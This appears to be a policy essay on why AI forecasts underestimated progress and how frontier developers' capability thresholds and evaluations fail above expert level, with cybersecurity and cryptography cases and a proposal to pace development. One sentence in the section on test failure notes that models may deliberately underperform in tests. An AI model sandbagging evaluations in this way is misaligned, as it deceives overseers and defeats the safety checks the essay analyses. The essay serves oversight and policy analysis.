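| LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
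| Share of work tasks done with AI help | most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue | superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most about both test scores. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the median expert expected a score of 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of at least 90% by then.

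Errors in FrontierMath's original answer key may have made the experts' forecast of 75% unreachable however good AI became, and part of the jump from 40% to 94% came from Epoch AI's corrections. The experts still underestimated the pace of progress, because systems now solve nearly all the problems.

Todd's measures are also not separate tests of the forecasters. Better models raise mathematics scores, programming scores and revenue together, so a single underestimate of the pace of progress can look like five separate errors. Timing also biases the results, because a forecast that an event would happen at the end of 2026 can already have proved too late by October, but can't yet have proved too early. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* describes the same problem with 41 questions about dates. Six of the seven events that had happened came earlier than predicted, but questions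 about any events that were going to come late were still open.

The verdict on forecasters also depends on which forecasts people choose. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) scores the "loudest public predictions". Four of the five it had settled by September were wrong, including one that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions are a tiny sample, but they show how a list of bold claims can make forecasters look too optimistic over much the same period.

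"Almost everyone" is too strong for short-range forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of forecasts for that year. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Todd's evidence that forecasters expected progress to be too slow is more convincing for forecasts several years ahead, especially in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054.

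### Writing better questions

Naming a task and a comparison group in advance prevents people from redefining success later, but forecasters also have to say how much human help they allow. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires an AI system "operating independently", which would probably exclude the Riemann proof because of Levent Alpöge's part in it. A small play-money market, *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, gave AI a 3% chance and human–AI collaboration 20%, but even someone who had foreseen the November proof exactly might have been unsure which of the two to choose.

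A question also needs a way to settle the answer if experts can't judge it. This is easy for a theorem, because the question could name the formal statement in Mathlib and count the theorem as proved once several independent checkers accept a proof. The Riemann hypothesis would have passed that test within a day or so, but both of these markets require publication in a journal.

When no program can check the answer, the Forecasting Research Institute sometimes asks its panel to predict what panelists will think in 2030. This always produces an answer, but it measures opinion, which may lag behind what AI can do. A forecast that 23% of panelists will say progress has been rapid is also easy to misread as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The institute confused the two and had to correct its report, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

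Forecasters should not assume that progress will stop at human level. One panelist reasonably argued that it might, because training a system to surpass experts could be a different problem from training it to match them. But in chess, the best program's rating rose from 2,902 in 2006 to 3,558 in 2020, or 47 points a year, according to AI Impacts. That is slightly faster than the pace before programs passed people, though gains against other programs may overstate gains against humans.

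It's unclear whether AI forecasters are an exception. They drew almost level with Metaculus's professionals in spring 2026 and barely gained on them over the summer, but Wilson gives a p-value of 0.784 for the latest change, so the data can't show whether progress has stalled. Nobody knows how far anyone could beat the professionals on these questions, either.

Forecasters erred more by reacting too little to public results than by overlooking companies' internal models. Allowing for internal models is sensible but would have corrected only a small part of the error. Scientific American reported that in First Proof's February round, companies' internal efforts did far better than their public models, so outsiders who relied on the public models underestimated what was possible. But developers announced the main results of autumn 2026 within days or weeks of obtaining them, a delay too short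 to explain why the Metaculus median for the Riemann hypothesis was off by about nine years.

### Will success spread to AI research?

The Riemann proof renewed a dispute about how far AI's success in fields where results can be checked will spread to other fields. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky argues that the same methods should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. Häggström agrees, noting that AI research has much in common with mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, where AI has advanced greatly in the past year. He thinks AI may be able to start improving itself in a self-reinforcing cycle within months.

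Others think mathematics may suit AI better than other fields do. Williams suggests that the intelligence needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. AI could then solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Williams also thinks proving the hypothesis resembles the mathematical work involved in improving AI models, so the ability might still carry over to AI research.

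The rapid gains in programming are good evidence that success has spread to other work that a computer can check. AI research is partly this kind of work, because a researcher can try a new training method, measure the resulting model and keep the method if the score improves.

Testing an idea in AI research is much slower and more expensive than checking a proof. If one idea in a hundred works and each test costs $10, finding a good idea costs about $1,000. If each test means training a model for $100,000, it costs about $10 million. Small experiments are cheaper, but a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. So AI could become better than researchers at proposing ideas and still speed up progress only modestly if computing power limits how many it can test.

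Another objection is that an early proof may only show that the Riemann hypothesis was easier than people thought. Häggström quotes a reply from Nate Soares, who also writes about the dangers of AI. Soares accepts the point but argues that much more efficient AI methods may then also be easier to find than people think. His argument is a good reason to take that possibility more seriously, but it doesn't show that such methods exist.

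Evidence outside mathematics and programming is mixed. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists a candidate framework for a quantum theory of gravity among the AI-assisted results from ten days in November. AI systems are producing work in physics, but a candidate theory still has to survive experts' scrutiny and, if possible, experiments. VentureBeat also notes that people still set the research agenda and supply the initial strategies.

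Todd found no large effects of AI on economic output or employment so far, as most forecasters had expected. This is weak evidence about AI's ability, because businesses can take years to adopt a tool that already works.

Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, takes a middle position. Snider accepts that AI will soon make similar leaps in AI research, but observes that AI produced superhuman research before it could act independently across a wide range of real-world tasks, even though companies were training for both. That order fits the view that AI progresses faster where answers are easy to check. It gives little reassurance about AI research, where much of the work is writing code and measuring the result.

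## How should capability thresholds work above expert level?

Forecasts of AI progress have been wrong by years, so most safety rules depend on what a model can do, not on a date. A *capability threshold* is a level of AI ability at which a developer or a law requires extra safeguards. Most developers' safety policies have them, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that laws in California, New York and the European Union build on these policies.

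To set a threshold, a developer describes a dangerous ability, such as helping someone without specialist training to make a known biological weapon. Testers look for signs of it, usually with questions and exercises that stand in for the real task. The developer's leaders then decide whether the model has the ability. If they think it does, the developer applies safeguards, such as blocking dangerous requests, admitting only approved users, or protecting the model better against theft.

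### Novices, professionals and the best teams

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Each area has a High threshold, which requires safeguards before release, and a Critical threshold, which requires them during development. OpenAI (2026) called this framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

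Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, worked similarly. According to GovAI, the company promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, gives more space to regular risk reports, outside reviews and recommendations for the whole industry. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) centres on "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards.

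The table paraphrases some of the thresholds as they stood in 2025.

| Compared with | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | helps people with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon | helps people with a basic technical background make such weapons | helps attackers with few or moderate resources cause severe harm |
| Professionals | helps each researcher as much as a mid-career engineer would | does all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic | – |
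| The best teams, or beyond | is a "superhuman research-scientist agent" | fits two years of AI progress into one | does the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |

Some of these have since changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons.

Thresholds about novices are the easiest to test, because experts can judge what a novice achieves with the model's help. Testers can check thresholds about professionals against a human baseline. Google DeepMind's threshold, which compares a model with *any* of the company's own teams, is close to the expert frontier and includes a cost, but testing it would require comparing the model with the company's best researchers for months. "Superhuman" could mean better than a typical scientist or better than the best team.

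### What "reached" means

Developers more often say they can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold than announce that it definitely has. Anthropic gave this reason for applying stricter safeguards against weapons risks to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI began treating models as High capability in biology in July 2025 and in cybersecurity in February 2026, both as a precaution. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off an early-warning alert for cyberattacks without reaching the critical level.

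On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said the same about a Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites experts' assessments and a few days of internal tests of its Astra model. By 1 September the company was saying Astra had reached the threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). It still planned to release the model broadly, but would at first limit its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. In November Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had activated part of its own policy.

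It makes sense to treat a capability threshold as reached if developers can't rule it out and a mistake could be disastrous. But as models improve, developers will be able to rule out less, and this standard will no longer distinguish between models. OpenAI's 2025 framework has no cybersecurity level above Critical, so a model far stronger than Astra would get the same label.

### Why tests fail above expert level

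Safety tests, like other tests, can't distinguish between models that get the maximum score. Suppose a developer sets a threshold at 32 out of 40 hacking exercises, the score of a good professional, and two models solve all 40. One may be slightly better than the professional, while the other can break into systems that no professional could. The developer can't tell from their scores that one needs stronger safeguards than the other.

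Reviewers also have to establish what a model can't do, and they start from the attacks they know. Go professionals used KataGo for years without finding the trick that beats it. Similarly, a stronger mathematician might break a cipher that a cryptographer sees no way to break.

More testing helps, but testers may need to make as many attempts as an attacker would. If a model fails at a task 3,000 times in a row, its chance of success per attempt is probably below 0.1%. But if the chance were exactly 0.1%, an attacker who made 3,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. Models may also underperform in tests.

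### Claude Mythos Preview and software flaws

Before announcing Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic's own researchers discovered how good it was at finding security flaws. The model had largely saturated their existing cybersecurity tests, so they asked it to look for unknown flaws in real software. One flaw it found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that the model could find and exploit vulnerabilities on its own in almost every piece of software tested.

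Finding an old flaw in well-studied code is better evidence of above-expert ability than a test score, because many skilled people had the time and motive to find the flaw, and anyone can confirm it by running the exploit.

Anthropic withheld the model from general release and gave it to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. It did this by choice, as no cybersecurity threshold in its policy required it.

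Governments and other companies reacted over the following months. In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI-powered attacks on advanced systems might be months away, according to a statement quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies issued a similar warning in August.

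In June, the US Commerce Department went further and ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* describes the national security concerns behind the order as undefined. Developers can't stay below a threshold that the government hasn't defined, and outsiders couldn't judge whether this one was set at the right level.

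### The weaknesses in cryptography

In July Anthropic announced that researchers using Mythos Preview had found two new cryptographic attacks. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other works on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack is much easier to check than the AES result, which is a subtle speed-up. Anyone can run the HAWK attack against a weaker version of the scheme and see within hours whether it recovers the secret key. A Lean proof can help check the AES result, but an expert often still has to confirm that the formal statement is the right one.

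More serious findings stayed secret for months. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been in private talks with the US government since the summer. The companies told the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's AI testing centre that they were progressing faster than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause this work, partly because it feared China would steal it, and it is unclear whether they all did.

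On 2 December, the NSA issued a public notice calling the discoveries "a significant threat". In another notice that day, it and two other federal bodies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) quotes both. The notices are compatible if the weaknesses are real but too expensive to exploit for now. Even so, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), cybersecurity experts struggled to work out how serious the threat was, and the price of Bitcoin plunged.

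Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the government, restricted access to the findings and strengthened the safeguards on their internal and commercial models. They also planned to move their systems to newer, unaffected standards by the first half of 2027, several years ahead of their previous schedule.

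Two separate discoveries make a simple mistake less likely. But the companies did not name any algorithm and withheld their methods and exact timelines, so outside cryptographers cannot check the work or determine when the ability emerged. By contrast, most of the autumn's mathematical results became public within days or weeks.

Neither company cited a capability threshold in the statement. A threshold gives a yes-or-no result, but people deciding how quickly to replace their encryption need to know how much computing power an attack takes and how fast that amount is falling.

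### Measuring effects and rates of progress

Cryptography tests are also harder to saturate, because testers can adjust the difficulty. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, at least ten in the full version. A tester can start a model on a version with few rounds and add more until the model fails, so the test saturates only if the model breaks the full cipher. The tester can then compare the result with the best published human attack.

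A threshold based on effects like this doesn't need experts who can match the model. However, an effect appears only if somebody tries the task, so a model that could break a cipher looks harmless until someone asks it to. The direct test for biological weapons would be to make one, so testers must use safer substitutes, and experts must judge whether success on the substitute means success on the real thing.

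Other thresholds use the rate of progress. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement includes achieving a generation's worth of model improvement in about four weeks, a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI would go through about three generations before meeting this condition, which is very late for a warning. OpenAI therefore also lists a "superhuman" researcher as an earlier sign, but this again raises the problem of measuring superhuman ability.

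Anthropic's older threshold was two years of progress in one, measured against the average rate from 2018 to 2024. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help as without it. METR's baseline was therefore progress without AI help, rather than the 2018 to 2024 average. When results are this close to double, the choice of baseline could decide whether a company has to act.

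### Lower thresholds

A developer can also set a threshold well below the dangerous level of capability. Google DeepMind (2025) applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, and in April 2026 it added "Tracked Capability Levels". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes these as an improvement but criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement.

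The best place for a capability threshold is around the level of a competent professional, where human baselines still work. Once a model passes that threshold, the developer would assume that it might be far more capable than the tests show.

The margin has to cover at least the progress between tests. On Epoch AI's index, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 166 for Astra in September 2026, or about 1.2 points a month. A developer that tests every three months would need a margin of nearly four points for progress alone, and more for measurement error and sudden jumps.

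Lower thresholds cause more false alarms. Suppose ten of every hundred new models are dangerous, and a test with a low threshold catches all ten but also flags a fifth of the harmless ones. It raises 28 alarms, 18 of them false. If each alarm delays a model by six weeks, the false ones add up to 108 weeks of delay. That delay may be worth accepting to catch all ten, but developers who see mostly false alarms will be tempted to raise the threshold.

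### Evaluators with access to internal models

Developers found both the software flaws and the cryptographic weaknesses before anyone outside could test the models. Rules that apply only at release would therefore have come too late to govern the research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive proposes laws that would put outside evaluators inside companies. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) explains that companies would also have to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally. The government or licensed testers could block training as well as releases. Anthropic agreed in October to independent assessment by METR.

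Evaluators with this access could see a model's results weeks or months before the public does. They could also check whether the company had tried hard enough to find dangerous abilities. But like other experts, they have trouble judging work beyond their own. Anthropic's August risk report includes a review by Claude, which might catch mistakes that people miss, but a model's opinion of its own developer's risk assessment isn't independent.

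A government agency can have both the experts and the power to act. VandeHei writes that the NSA already examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The NSA also has its own uses for such models. According to reports cited by the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the agency to work on offensive cyber operations. An agency that attacks foreign systems has a reason to keep weaknesses secret, but in December the NSA urged everyone to replace the affected encryption. Published criteria would make it easier to tell which interest drove a decision.

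### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei's most novel proposal is to make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a model that is significantly more capable than its predecessors to help build the next one. A government agency could extend the delay, which is meant to prevent a cycle in which each model builds a better one too fast for people to check. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security work.

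The rule still needs a capability test, but one that compares a new model with older ones, as engine tournaments do. Nobody then has to know how the model compares with the best experts. But saturated benchmarks can't show differences between models. Parekh reports that Amodei credits OpenAI with a way to compare models based on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. This needs no expert graders, but better prediction doesn't show which dangerous tasks a model has learned to do.

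Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that a 14-day wait is far too short. He assumes six more model generations before people lose control and no progress during the waits, so the waits would gain 84 days in total. That figure may be too high, because researchers would keep working with the older model. If the new model would have doubled their speed, two weeks without it delays them by only one week. Six waits would then gain 42 days at 14 days each, or 270 days at 90 days each. Häggström thinks companies should stop unconditionally instead.

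Delays also have drawbacks. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei calls "very substantial". Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another and that their lead over China is seldom longer than six to twelve months. A company that waited 90 days on its own could therefore lose much of its lead over American rivals. A law requiring every American developer to wait would remove that disadvantage, but American developers could still lose ground to foreign ones.

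In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what "pacing" AI would mean in practice. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as controlling when developers build AI above a specified level of capability. That definition is clear, but a regulator would still need a way to tell when a model has passed that level.

### Regulatory capture and liability

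David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would shape the rules to suit themselves (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits on frontier*, 2026). Some supporters of regulation share the worry. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) rejects the view that AI needs no regulation but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

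The plan would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so it wouldn't burden most small firms, but a firm that was catching up would face the costs just as it became a serious competitor. The risk of regulatory capture is greatest if leading developers define the abilities, design the tests and decide who is qualified to run them. Amodei argues, in passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that states should be free to set stricter rules and that companies should stay liable for harm even if they comply with the law. An industry looking for protection would usually ask for the opposite, so his position on these other laws counts somewhat against the charge of capture.

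*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks prefers product liability to government approval. The advantage of liability is that nobody has to measure a model's ability in advance, because a court can look at the harm the model caused. Amodei wants to keep liability but doesn't think it is enough. It works only after the damage is done, and only if the victim can trace it. Someone whose messages were secretly decrypted might never find out, let alone show which model helped the attacker.
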